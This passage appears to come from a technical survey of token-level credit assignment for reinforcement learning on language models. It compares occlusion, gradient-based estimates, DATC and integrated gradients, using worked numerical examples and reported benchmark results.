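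Li and colleagues justify the measure with a bound: replacing token $t$ changes the probability of a correct answer by at most $\sqrt{I_t/2}$, which is 0.1 for a score of 0.02. A low score therefore shows that the token has little influence while the rest of the solution stays fixed. A high score is weaker evidence, since the replacement may only have moved probability from one wrong answer to another. Redundancy also remains a problem, because if a solution calculates 12 in one line and repeats it in the next, the policy can still use the copy when the first 12 is hidden.

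To test whether decisive tokens get high scores, Li and colleagues sampled 500 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B. In a correct solution, they replaced one token with the policy's second most likely choice. The policy then rewrote everything after it, always taking the most likely token. If the new answer was wrong, the original token counted as pivotal. They ranked all tokens by score and measured the share of pivotal tokens that fell within several cutoffs from the top. OAR-P had the largest share at every cutoff. Both versions did much better than entropy, which measures how uncertain the policy was when it chose a token.

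This is a demanding test because, unlike occlusion, it lets the rest of the solution change. But it starts from correct solutions, so it identifies tokens that could have ruined a correct solution, not tokens that caused a wrong answer. Rewriting the ending can also change the answer without any change to the token. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) notes that even feeding the same tokens back into a model gives slightly different outputs, because the order of rounding operations changes. Rewriting each ending after the original token would show how often the answer flips without a replacement.

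Training gave the following accuracies on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Weights on the tokens | Reported average | Average for single attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (GRPO) | 51.3% | 49.8% |
| Random | 51.1% | 49.6% |
| Entropy | 52.5% | 51.1% |
| OAR-G | 53.2% | 51.6% |
| OAR-P | 53.7% | 51.9% |

The reported average is hard to interpret because it combines single-attempt accuracy on five benchmarks with the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts on three of them. On single-attempt accuracy alone, OAR-P's gain over GRPO shrinks from 2.4 to 2.1 points, and entropy weights achieve more than half of that gain. Random weights give no improvement, so uneven weighting alone does not explain the gain. OAR-P scored highest, followed by OAR-G and then GRPO, on both Qwen2.5-Math-7B (59.5%, 59.2% and 57.3%) and a model with 1.5 billion parameters (49.7%, 49.2% and 47.8%).

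Li and colleagues measured training update time per generated token. The gradient version, OAR-G, took 1.4 times as long as GRPO. The occlusion version, OAR-P, took 4.2 times as long as GRPO when it processed all altered copies in one batch, and 18.7 times as long when it processed them one at a time. Even with batching, occlusion therefore took three times as long as the gradient version, and it scored 0.3 to 0.5 points higher.

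They also compared three ways to describe the policy's prediction. Averaging its raw outputs over the answer positions scored 78.4% on MATH-500, compared with 78.0% for using only the last position and 77.3% for using the likelihood of the written answer. The likelihood is close to what GRAIL differentiates, yet GRAIL beat OAR-G in the comparison by Pala and colleagues, so the best number to explain may depend on the attribution method.

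### Why OAR-G is not a first-order estimate

Li and colleagues describe the OAR-G score as a first-order approximation of how strongly perturbing a token would affect the answer. A first-order approximation estimates a change from the slope at the starting point. But the slope of the divergence is zero there, because the divergence is 0 when nothing changes and can never be negative. The divergence is therefore a second-order effect, roughly proportional to the square of a small change. For example, if a yes-or-no answer has even odds, shifting its log-odds by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.00125, and shifting them by 0.2 gives 0.0050, four times as much.

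OAR-G gets a nonzero slope by first adding random noise to the embeddings of all reasoning tokens. Let $\varepsilon$ be the noise on all of them together. For small noise, and with the original prediction $P_0$ held fixed as the target,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0 \,\|\, P_\varepsilon) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top F\, \varepsilon, \qquad \text{with gradient} \approx F\varepsilon.$$

The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the prediction is to changes in the embeddings. OAR-G multiplies the part of $F\varepsilon$ that belongs to token $t$ by the token's embedding and takes the absolute value:

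$$I_t^{\text{grad}} \approx \big|\langle (F\varepsilon)_t,\, e_t\rangle\big|.$$

The OAR-G score thus depends on the noise drawn, including the noise on other tokens, and doubling the noise doubles the score. Occlusion moves only token $t$, by $\delta = e_\varnothing - e_t$. For a small move, the resulting divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F_{tt}\,\delta$, where $F_{tt}$ is the block of $F$ for that token. This expression contains no random noise, so OAR-G does not approximate the OAR-P score.

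The ranking of tokens can still be useful. If only two answer tokens are plausible, the noise multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, so the ranking matches the one gradient times embedding would give for the log-odds between those two answers. With more plausible answers, different draws of the noise emphasise different answers, and the order can change. For example, if one token's score is typically twice another's and the two respond to unrelated parts of the noise, the typically lower-scoring token ranks higher in about 30% of draws.

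Averaging over several draws would make the ranking more stable, but each draw needs another forward and backward pass. Pala and colleagues suspect that, in long solutions, the noise-based signal diverges from what the answer check accepts, which might explain why OAR-G performed worse than plain GRPO on Qwen3-8B.

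## Scores from one backward pass: saliency and gradient times embedding

We can use gradients to estimate all the occlusion scores of a response at once. For a response of 500 tokens, this takes one forward pass and one backward pass, while occlusion takes 501 forward passes. The estimates are approximate because the method treats the reward model's score as a linear function of each token embedding.

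### The first-order estimate

Let $g_i = \nabla_{e_i} s$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding of token $i$. If this embedding moves by a small vector $\delta$ while everything else stays fixed, the score changes by about $g_i^\top \delta$, the inner product of the gradient and the move. Occlusion moves the embedding from $e_i$ to $e_\varnothing$, so $\delta = e_\varnothing - e_i$, and the score of the altered response is about

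$$s(E) + g_i^\top (e_\varnothing - e_i),$$

where $E$ stands for the embeddings of the original response. The occlusion score is the original score minus the altered one, which gives

$$a_i \approx g_i^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing).$$

This is gradient times embedding, with the replacement token as the attribution baseline. If the baseline is the zero vector, the formula simplifies to $g_i^\top e_i$.

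The following table gives a worked example for two tokens of the Canberra response, using invented two-entry embeddings and a padding embedding of (0, 0.5).

| | "Canberra" | "five" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Embedding | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Embedding minus padding | (2, 0.5) | (1, 2.5) |
| Estimate with the padding token | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| Estimate with the zero vector | 2.0 | −1.0 |
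| Length of the gradient | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The estimate credits "Canberra" and blames "five". Its size depends on the baseline, although the gradients are the same in both cases.

Backpropagation from the score to the inputs gives the gradient at every token embedding in a single pass. All 500 estimates can use this pass because they all start from the original response. Each estimate then takes only one subtraction and one inner product to account for the replacement token. Occlusion needs a separate pass for each altered response, since each one is a new input.

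Nanda's *Attribution Patching* estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the whole calculation takes about as much as three forward passes. Trying a second replacement token afterwards takes almost no extra compute, whereas occlusion would need another 500 forward passes.

### Why a whole token is a large step

The estimate leaves out everything that makes the score curve. With the next term included, the occlusion score is

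$$a_i = g_i^\top(e_i - e_\varnothing) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_i\, \delta - \dots,$$

where the matrix $H_i$ describes how the gradient itself changes as the embedding of token $i$ moves. For a tiny $\delta$ the second term is negligible, because it shrinks with the square of the step. But real tokens are isolated points in the embedding space, so the step from one token to another is never tiny.

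The omitted term can even reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose the embedding of "Canberra" moves in a straight line to the padding embedding, and the score a fraction $t$ of the way along is $1 + 0.5t - 3.5t^2$. The score starts at 1.0 and ends at −2.0, so the occlusion score is still 3.0. But the score initially rises at a rate of 0.5, so the first-order estimate for the correct answer is −0.5.

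Interpretability researchers apply the same formula to values inside language models and call it attribution patching. They run a model on two similar prompts and estimate how the output for one would change if some internal value came from the other. Nanda found the estimate decent for small parts, such as the output of one attention head, but bad for the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer takes as input and adds to. At the bottom of the network this vector is essentially the token embedding, so replacing a token is closer to replacing the residual stream, where the estimate is bad.

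Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors for 14 combinations of model and task, with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects in each combination, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In one GPT-2 example, an attention head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by the estimate. These percentages don't carry over directly to reward models, because Zhang and Wang changed internal values rather than input embeddings. The error for a particular reward model can be measured by computing exact occlusion scores for a sample of tokens and comparing them with the gradient estimates.

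*AtP* (2024) explains that part of the trouble comes from attention. The attention weight from one position to another is an S-shaped function of how well the two match, and the function is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a match value of 6 gives a weight of 0.998, and replacing the token lowers the match to −2 and the weight to 0.12. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate predicts a drop of 0.02 instead of 0.88, which greatly understates the token's effect.

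*XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that gradient times input generally fails to preserve the total score from one layer to the next when attention is involved, because a token influences an attention head both through the content it supplies and through the attention weights it helps to set. The explanation can therefore give some heads too much weight and others too little.

Another possible source of error was layer normalization, which rescales the vectors between layers and which Nanda had singled out as a difficult nonlinearity. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this on a version of GPT-2 Small without layer normalization and found that the estimates for the residual stream were no more accurate. This fits Zhang and Wang's finding that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times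 that of the changed component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Inspecting or fixing one kind of layer is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Zhang and Wang propose adding the second-order term, which they compute with an extra backward pass. On a task where GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name, this reduced the error from 18.1% to 12.0%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.0%. But for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a single correction on the same kind of task raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, because the change was too large for even a second-order formula. Five steps reduced it to 18.0%.

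The correction isn't worth using for token rewards. It has to run separately for each token, since one calculation for all tokens would mix in the interactions between them. Scoring the response again with the token replaced takes a single forward pass and gives the exact effect. For interpretability, Nanda suggests a better approach, which is to rank everything by the estimate and then check the top candidates exactly. In training, this would correct tokens with inflated estimates but miss those that the estimate wrongly puts near zero. Checking a few randomly chosen tokens as well would show how common such misses are.

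### Saliency norms

Saliency reduces the gradient to its size and ignores the embedding. The two usual versions are

$$\lVert g_i \rVert_1 = \sum_j |g_{i,j}| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert g_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j g_{i,j}^2}.$$

Neither norm can be negative. In the table above, the gradients for "Canberra" and "five" have the same length, so the $L_2$ norm gives both tokens a score of 1.0. The $L_1$ norm gives both 1.4. These scores alone don't distinguish the correct word from the wrong one.

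The norms measure how sensitive the score is at a position. To first order, $\lVert g_i \rVert_2$ is the largest increase in score from moving the embedding a distance of 1, and $\lVert g_i \rVert_1$ is the largest increase if every entry may change by up to 1. In both cases, the best direction may not lead to any real token. The norms also do not depend on how far the token is from its replacement, whereas the first-order estimate equals the length of the gradient times that distance times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the step from one embedding to the other.

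High sensitivity can mean that a token is very good, that it is very bad, or that a different token there would change the score a lot. Sensitivity is useful for finding positions worth attention, but as a weight it doesn't distinguish errors from sound steps, and GRAIL's unsigned score has the same drawback.

### The estimators of P2T and Grad2Reward

Wu and colleagues call their method P2T, for process-to-token. It uses the first-order estimate with the padding token as the baseline, which did better than three alternatives in their tests:

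$$I_i = \nabla_{e_i} R_s^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing),$$

where $R_s$ is the process reward model's score for the step that contains token $i$. They present the gradient purely as a cheaper way to get the occlusion score.

Computing separate gradients for each step's score takes one backward pass per step, so a 20-step solution needs 20, though they can share a forward pass. Differentiating the sum of the step scores would take only one backward pass, but the tokens of step 2 would then also receive gradients from step 5, whose score depends on everything before it. This could help when an error in step 2 makes step 5 wrong.

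It is uncertain which estimator produced P2T's best result. The conference version by Wu and colleagues reports 52.6% average accuracy for the first-order estimate and 53.8% for integrated gradients. Their revision of October 2026 gives the same two numbers but attributes both to the first-order estimate, with 52.6% for token rewards that keep its sign and 53.8% for token rewards that use only its size. The size of the estimate still depends on the token and its replacement, so it is not a saliency norm. Until the labels are settled, the 53.8% is not firm evidence for the first-order estimate.

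Grad2Reward, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the zero vector as its baseline and explains a judge's verdict $z$ instead of a reward model's score:

$$b_t = g_t^\top e_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla_{e_t} \log p_{\text{judge}}(z \mid x, o, c),$$

where $x$ is the question, $o$ the response and $c$ the rubric criterion. For mathematics they replace the log-probability with the score of a trained reward model and leave the rest of the formula unchanged.

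They justify the formula by imagining that every embedding in the response moves to zero at the same time. To first order, the log-probability then changes by the sum of all the $b_t$:

$$F(e_1,\dots,e_T) - F(0,\dots,0) \approx \sum_t g_t^\top e_t,$$

with $F$ for the judge's log-probability. From this they conclude that the token scores add up approximately to the reward of the whole response, apart from a constant.

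The argument requires the log-probability to stay roughly linear until the entire response has turned into zero vectors, an input that no judge is trained on. This is a much stronger assumption than P2T's, which is that the score is roughly linear while one token changes. The total also doesn't affect the final rewards, because Zhang and colleagues pass the $b_t$ through a softmax, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1 whatever their sum was. The formula may still rank tokens usefully, but this has to be tested in experiments.

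### What happened when norms replaced the signed score

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct three times with the same procedure, once each with gradient times embedding, the $L_1$ norm and the $L_2$ norm as the token score. A larger model then graded the answers on two medical and two scientific question sets.

They report that both norms clearly beat GRPO, but the scores in the row labelled GRPO (32.2, 27.7, 41.2 and 36.2) match those they report elsewhere for the model before any training. The table below uses the actual GRPO scores from their main results.

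| Token score | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| None, GRPO | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 | 41.7 |
| $L_1$ norm | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 | 41.3 |
| $L_2$ norm | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| Gradient times embedding | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 44.6 |

Both norms beat GRPO on RaR-Medicine and ResearchQA, lose to it on HealthBench and RaR-Science, and are level with it on average. In this experiment, then, knowing which tokens the judge is sensitive to, but not in which direction, gave no overall improvement. Gradient times embedding beats GRPO on all four sets, by an average of 2.9 points. It also beats both norms on every set except ResearchQA, where the $L_1$ norm is 0.6 points ahead.

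The sign may help because it lets the softmax give less reward to tokens that made the favourable verdict less likely. For example, at a temperature of 1, which leaves the scores unscaled, two tokens with scores of +1 and −1 get 88% and 12% of the reward. If a norm gives both tokens a score of 1, they get 50% each.

However, switching to a norm changes the size of the scores as well as their sign. When a gradient has 1,500 entries of equal size, its $L_1$ norm is about 39 times its $L_2$ norm. At the same temperature, larger scores make the softmax concentrate the reward on fewer tokens, which could explain some of the differences in the table. Tuning the temperature separately for each score and repeating the runs with several random seeds would give a fairer comparison.

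### A token can beat a blank and still be a poor choice

Even an exact occlusion score compares a token with padding, which the policy would never have written. Hu and colleagues object that an update shifts probability between competing tokens, so a useful score must account for the competitors. Suppose the policy writes a word that raises the reward by 1 point relative to padding, but the word it usually writes instead raises it by 2. Making the first word more likely can then lower the average reward.

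Their method, Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment (DATC), extends gradient times embedding to every token the policy could have chosen. At one position, let $g$ be the gradient at the embedding of the token actually written, and $w_b$ the reward model's embedding for candidate $b$. The candidate's reward slope is

$$v(b) = g^\top w_b.$$

To first order, replacing the written token $a$ with $b$ changes the score by $v(b) - v(a)$. If the policy gives candidate $b$ the probability $p(b)$, the average slope is $\mu = \sum_b p(b)\,v(b)$, and candidate $b$ differs from this average by

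$$C(b) = v(b) - \mu = g^\top\Big(w_b - \sum_c p(c)\, w_c\Big).$$

DATC also uses gradient times embedding, but its attribution baseline is the average of the candidates' embeddings, weighted by the policy's probabilities. It therefore doesn't need a padding token or a zero vector.

Choosing a token is a discrete step with no gradient, so Hu and colleagues use a straight-through estimator to connect $C$ to training. The forward pass scores the real response, while the backward pass treats the embedding at this position as the policy's average embedding.

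The policy computes its probabilities by applying a softmax to one number per candidate, called a logit. Raising the logit of $b$ makes $b$ more likely and lowers the probabilities of the other candidates in proportion to their current values. The average slope $\mu$ then changes at the rate $p(b)\,C(b)$. Dividing by $\sigma$, the spread of scores in the GRPO group, puts this rate on the same scale as the advantages.

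GRPO, for its part, reinforces the written token $a$ by moving the logits along the gradient of $\log p(a)$. That gradient is $1 - p(a)$ for $a$ and $-p(b)$ for every other candidate. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up gives the directional credit

$$d = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[p(a)\,C(a) - \sum_b p(b)^2\, C(b)\Big].$$

The credit is the rate at which the estimated score rises as GRPO reinforces $a$. In a response with a negative advantage, GRPO suppresses $a$, so the effect on the estimated score has the opposite sign.

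Suppose three candidates have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and reward slopes 1, 2 and −1, and let $\sigma$ be 1. The average slope is $0.5 + 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.9$, and the sum in the formula is $0.025 + 0.099 - 0.076 = 0.048$.

| If the policy wrote | Probability | Slope $v$ | Slope minus average $C$ | $p\,C$ | Credit $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Token 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.282 |
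| Token 3 | 0.2 | −1 | −1.9 | −0.38 | −0.428 |

Token 1 has a positive slope, so gradient times embedding with a zero baseline would credit it with 1, but its directional credit is almost zero. For a small update, every 0.190 of probability that token 1 gains comes from token 2 (0.126) and token 3 (0.064). Taking probability from token 2 lowers the score, which nearly cancels the increases from adding it to token 1 and taking it from token 3. The total effect is $0.190 \times 1 - 0.126 \times 2 + 0.064 \times 1 = 0.002$.

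Now suppose "Canberra" and "Sydney" again have probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the slope of "Canberra" is 3 points higher than that of "Sydney". "Canberra" then gets a directional credit of only 0.0006, while "Sydney" would get −0.059 if the policy wrote it.

Directional credit includes the factor $p(a)$, so rare tokens get little credit even when they are excellent. If the policy has a 1% chance of writing a token with a slope of 5, and otherwise writes one with a slope of 0, the better token is 4.95 above average but its credit is only 0.10. One update would hardly change its probability, so the immediate gain is small.

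Hu and colleagues also tried a version that uses the lengths of the two vectors but not the angle between them, much as a saliency norm does. The trained policy did worse than the untrained base model on all four of their measures. This isn't a clean test of norms, because the version still multiplies its scores by the response's advantage. In a bad response, the largest penalties therefore go to the positions with the smallest scores. Those are mostly tokens the policy was nearly certain about, such as the second half of a word, and suppressing them could damage its grammar. The norms in Grad2Reward didn't cause this kind of harm.

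DATC keeps some weaknesses of the simpler estimate. Moving from one real token to another is still a large step, so the candidates' slopes can be wrong for the same reasons as before. Like occlusion, it also holds the rest of the response fixed, so it can compare only the first tokens of "five" and "half a million".

The formula also assumes that the logits at each position can change independently, although all positions share the same network weights. To check this assumption, Hu and colleagues made one DATC update and one GRPO update on each of 100 batches of responses, always from the same starting model. They compared the extra gain that the formula predicted for DATC with the gain calculated from the actual change in the weights. DATC gained more in all 100 batches, and the predicted and calculated gains had a correlation of about 0.6. Because both calculations use the same first-order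 reward gradient, the test supports the assumption about logits but doesn't test whether the slopes are accurate. That would require putting the candidate tokens into the response and scoring it again.

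## Integrated gradients, saturation and paths through embedding space

Saliency and gradient times embedding both depend on the slope of the reward model's score at the finished response. If the score is flat there, the slope is zero even for a token that matters, a problem called saturation. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from an attribution baseline to the response, so it also includes the stretch where the score was still rising.

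### Saturation in a two-token response

Take again a response of two tokens, A and B, where either token alone is enough for 4 points. Let $a$ and $b$ measure how much of each token is present, from 0 at the attribution baseline to 1 for the real token, and let the score be

$$s(a,b) = 4\cdot\min(1,\,a+b).$$

In the actual response, $a = b = 1$. The sum is 2, past the point where the score stops rising, so a small change in either token has no effect and both gradients are 0. Gradient times embedding therefore gives both tokens 0, as occlusion did.

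Integrated gradients raises $a$ and $b$ together. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, both equal $\alpha$. With four steps, and the gradient taken at the midpoint of each, the calculation is:

| $\alpha$ | $a+b$ | Score | Gradient for A | Gradient for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.375 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.625 | 1.25 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.875 | 1.75 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 2 | 2 |

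Each token moved by 1, so each gets $1 \times 2 = 2$. The two scores add up to 4, the difference in reward between the full response and the baseline.

The method also corrects the opposite error. If both tokens are necessary and the score is $4ab$, gradient times embedding gives each token 4, which double counts just as occlusion does. Along the path, the gradient for each token is $4\alpha$, which averages 2, so each token gets 2 and the total is again 4. These are also the Shapley values in this case, though the two methods don't always agree.

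### The formula and its total

Let $E$ be the embeddings of the response and $E'$ those of the attribution baseline, with the prompt held fixed. The attribution score of token $i$ is

$$a_i = (e_i - e'_i)^\top \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i}\, s\big(E' + \alpha(E - E')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

Gradient times embedding has the same form, but uses only the gradient at $\alpha = 1$.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Write $h(\alpha) = s(E' + \alpha(E-E'))$ for the score along the path. Its slope is

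$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_i (e_i - e'_i)^\top\, \nabla_{e_i}\, s\big(E' + \alpha(E - E')\big).$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $h(1) - h(0)$, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the attribution scores. Therefore

$$\sum_i a_i = s(E) - s(E').$$

The arbitrary constant in a reward model's score cancels in this difference. The prompt has to keep its real embeddings along the whole path, or part of the total will be attributed to it. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which looks for the words that make a model classify a text as a test, sets the gradients of its instruction tokens to zero afterwards. This removes their share, but the remaining scores no longer add up to the full difference.

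The proof needs a score that changes continuously along the path. The score can have kinks but not jumps, which mixture-of-experts models can produce. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, and its choice can switch abruptly. Gradients on either side of the switch don't capture the jump, so the total stays wrong however many steps the sum uses. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compares recomputing the router's choice at every step with keeping the choice from the real input. Keeping the choice removes the jumps, but the total then describes a network with fixed routing, which may score the baseline differently from the original network.

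Completeness determines the total but not each token's share. Suppose the path in the example first raises $a$ from 0 to 1 and only then raises $b$. Token A gets all 4 points and B gets 0, and the total is still correct. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path on grounds of symmetry, because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. The argument is weaker for text than for their other applications, since tokens in different positions are rarely interchangeable.

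### How many steps

In practice a sum replaces the integral:

$$a_i \approx (e_i - e'_i)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_i}\, s\Big(E' + \tfrac{k}{m}(E - E')\Big).$$

This version, from Sundararajan and colleagues, takes the gradient at the end of each step instead of at the midpoint. With $m = 1$ it reduces to gradient times embedding. With five steps in the saturated example, two of the five gradients are 4 and the rest are 0, so each token gets 1.6. The total is 3.2 instead of 4, a completeness error of 20%. With 51 steps, the total is 3.92 and the error is 2%.

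Checking the error takes only one extra forward pass, to score the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding steps until the total is about right, and found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought it within 5%. For a highly nonlinear translation model, they used 100 to 1,000. A percentage error can be misleading for reward models, however. If the response scores 1.0 and the baseline scores 0.9, an error of 0.05 is 50% of the difference, although it may be small compared with the individual token scores. Comparing the error with the sum of the absolute token scores avoids this problem.

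Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, or about as much compute as three forward passes. For a 500-token response the costs compare as follows:

| Method | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Gradient times embedding | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 60 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 150 |
| Occlusion of every token | 501 |
| Integrated gradients, 300 steps | 900 |

Integrated gradients thus takes more compute than occlusion from 167 steps upward, or from about half that number if occlusion reuses stored values. The threshold is higher for longer responses, because only occlusion needs more passes as the number of tokens grows.

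A small completeness error doesn't guarantee good token scores. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) raised the number of steps from 50 to 250 for a BERT sentiment classifier, which reduced the average error from 0.304 to 0.055. But the explanations hardly improved. Removing the top-ranked fifth of the words lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.352, compared with 0.345 with 50 steps.

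The check can still catch programming errors. A linear model provides a stricter test, because each exact score is the weight times the difference from the baseline. The code for *The Attribution Contract* reproduced these scores to within one part in 100,000.

### Flat stretches along the path

In the two-token example, the flat half of the path adds nothing to either token's attribution because both gradients are exactly 0 there. In a real network, the gradients on a flat stretch can be large and cancel. If they averaged +3 for A and −3 for B over the second half, the score would stay flat, but A's attribution would rise by 1.5 to 3.5 and B's would fall by 1.5 to 0.5. The total would still be 4, so the completeness check would not reveal the problem.

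Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured saturation in three image classifiers, using 2,500 images and 200 steps. On average, the output completed 90% of its rise after 28% of the path for Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19. The rest of the path contributed only 10% of the rise, but the $L_2$ norm of its attribution scores was 1.7 to 2.5 times that of the scores from the earlier part.

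A variant called Split IG uses only the part of the path where the model's output rises. It ranked pixels better than the full path in a test that compares the effect of blanking out the highest-ranked pixels with that of blanking out the lowest-ranked. A larger gap between the two effects means a better ranking, and for Inception-v3 the gap was 0.284 with Split IG and 0.249 with the full path. Split IG's scores also changed less when the images had slight noise. Both improvements held for all three classifiers.

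These are image models, and the cutoff is harder to define for a reward model because its score may rise and fall several times between the baseline and the response. Miglani and colleagues' more general advice to plot the score and the size of the gradient along the path before trusting the average also applies to reward models.

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) had already reported the flattening inside networks. It scaled down 30 images and compared the activations in Inception's layers with those for the originals. In the deepest layer, the cosine distance was below 0.01 for every scaling factor above 0.6. Later work has tried bending the path around flat regions. *IG2* (2024) uses gradients to construct both the path and the baseline, so its improvement is hard to attribute to the path alone.

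### Saturation at the output

A judge's log-probability saturates for another reason. Suppose the verdict is true or false, $p$ is the probability of "true", and $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds. Then

$$\nabla_{e_i} \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla_{e_i} z .$$

The factor $1-p$ is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it does change the result of a softmax with a fixed temperature, which Zhang and colleagues use to turn attribution scores into shares of the reward. The table shows two tokens with log-odds scores of +2 and −2, at a temperature of 1.

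| Probability of the verdict | Log-probability scores | Shares of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +1 and −1 | 88% and 12% |
| 0.90 | +0.2 and −0.2 | 60% and 40% |
| 0.99 | +0.02 and −0.02 | 51% and 49% |

At $p = 0.99$ the scores are a hundredth of their log-odds values, so the reward is divided almost evenly among the tokens. An uncertain "true" from the judge concentrates the reward on a few tokens instead. A lower temperature concentrates the reward more in both cases, but no single temperature suits both.

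Integrated gradients only partly solves this. If the judge gives "true" a probability of 0.5 at the baseline and 0.99 for the response, the log-probability scores must add up to $\log(0.99/0.5) = 0.68$. That averages 0.0014 per token over 500 tokens, so the softmax stays close to uniform unless large positive and negative scores cancel. Log-odds scores would add up to 4.6. Differentiating the log-odds is a simpler fix that only requires subtracting the judge's logit for "false" from its logit for "true".

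When a process reward model outputs a probability instead of a log-probability, its gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$, as Miglani and colleagues show for classifiers. This factor is about 0.01 at both $p = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$, so attribution scores shrink as much for a step that is almost certainly wrong as for one that is almost certainly right. An ordinary reward model's score comes from a linear layer, so its gradient doesn't have this factor.

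### Points that are not tokens

With the invented embeddings used earlier, "Canberra" is (2, 1) and padding is (0, 0.5). The point halfway between them, (1, 0.75), is not the embedding of any token. In the middle of a straight path, every position in the response holds such a mixture. The reward model never learned to score these inputs, but integrated gradients uses the model's slopes at those points.

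*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) proposed keeping the path close to real words. The method starts from the word in the text and searches its nearest neighbours in the embedding space for a suitable next word. It then adjusts any coordinates that don't lie between the original word and the baseline, and repeats the search from there. The integral becomes a sum with steps of unequal size.

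The method did better than ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of three language models and three sets of film reviews, with padding as the baseline. Human annotators who saw 50 sentences from each of two sets also preferred its explanations. However, choosing the next word on the path at random from the whole vocabulary brought much of the same benefit. On IMDB reviews, masking the fifth of the words with the highest attributions lowered the log-probability of the predicted class by 0.446 for the straight path, 0.834 for random words and 0.878 for the best version of the method.

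Here, adding points also increases the completeness error, because it lengthens the path instead of refining it. Sanyal and Ren therefore inserted extra points halfway between existing ones. Three rounds of this reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9%, although the explanations became slightly worse.

Enguehard repeated the comparison with a different baseline, the mask token that BERT-like models learn to fill in. The straight path beat the discretized one in all nine combinations, both on this masking test and on one that deletes the top words. So the choice of baseline seems to have mattered more than how close the path stayed to real words.

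Enguehard objected to moving all the words at once, because the resulting mixture can have a different meaning from the original sentence. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding and leaves the others in place. It beat ordinary integrated gradients on the masking test in eight of nine combinations.

For token rewards, however, this is an expensive way to compute occlusion. Completeness applies to each word's path separately, so the attribution score of word $i$ is

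$$a_i = s(E) - s(E_{i \leftarrow \text{mask}}),$$

which is exactly the leave-one-token-out score with the mask as the replacement. The integral only provides a further breakdown by embedding coordinate, which the token reward adds up again. For 500 tokens and ten steps each, sequential integrated gradients takes 5,000 forward and backward passes, or about 15,000 forward passes' worth of compute, compared with 501 for occlusion. Enguehard needed about five days on one graphics card to explain 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT.

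Like occlusion, the method doesn't account for redundancy, so it gives both tokens 0 in the saturated example. Enguehard didn't include occlusion in the comparison, but the results are effectively evidence in its favour. That evidence calls for some caution, because tests that mask or delete words naturally suit a method that measures the effect of masking them.

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to explain a model trained on inputs with missing tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this with a diffusion language model, which learns to predict masked tokens at any position. Training covers only the two ends of the path from mask to token, not the blends between them, although the paper describes the whole path as covered. Most reward models are built from left-to-right language models, which usually have no mask token.

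### Why a path from zero misbehaves

Many applications start the path at zero vectors, so that the input at $\alpha$ is simply $\alpha E$. In most current language models this has an odd consequence. The first block begins with a normalization layer, which rescales the vector at each position to a standard length. Apart from constant factors and learned weights, it computes

$$N(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2 + c}},$$

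where the tiny constant $c$ prevents division by zero. As long as $c$ is negligible,

$$N(\alpha x) = \frac{\alpha x}{\alpha \lVert x\rVert} = N(x).$$

Halving every embedding ($\alpha = 0.5$) therefore leaves the input to the first attention layer unchanged, and that layer usually still receives the complete text at $\alpha = 0.2$.

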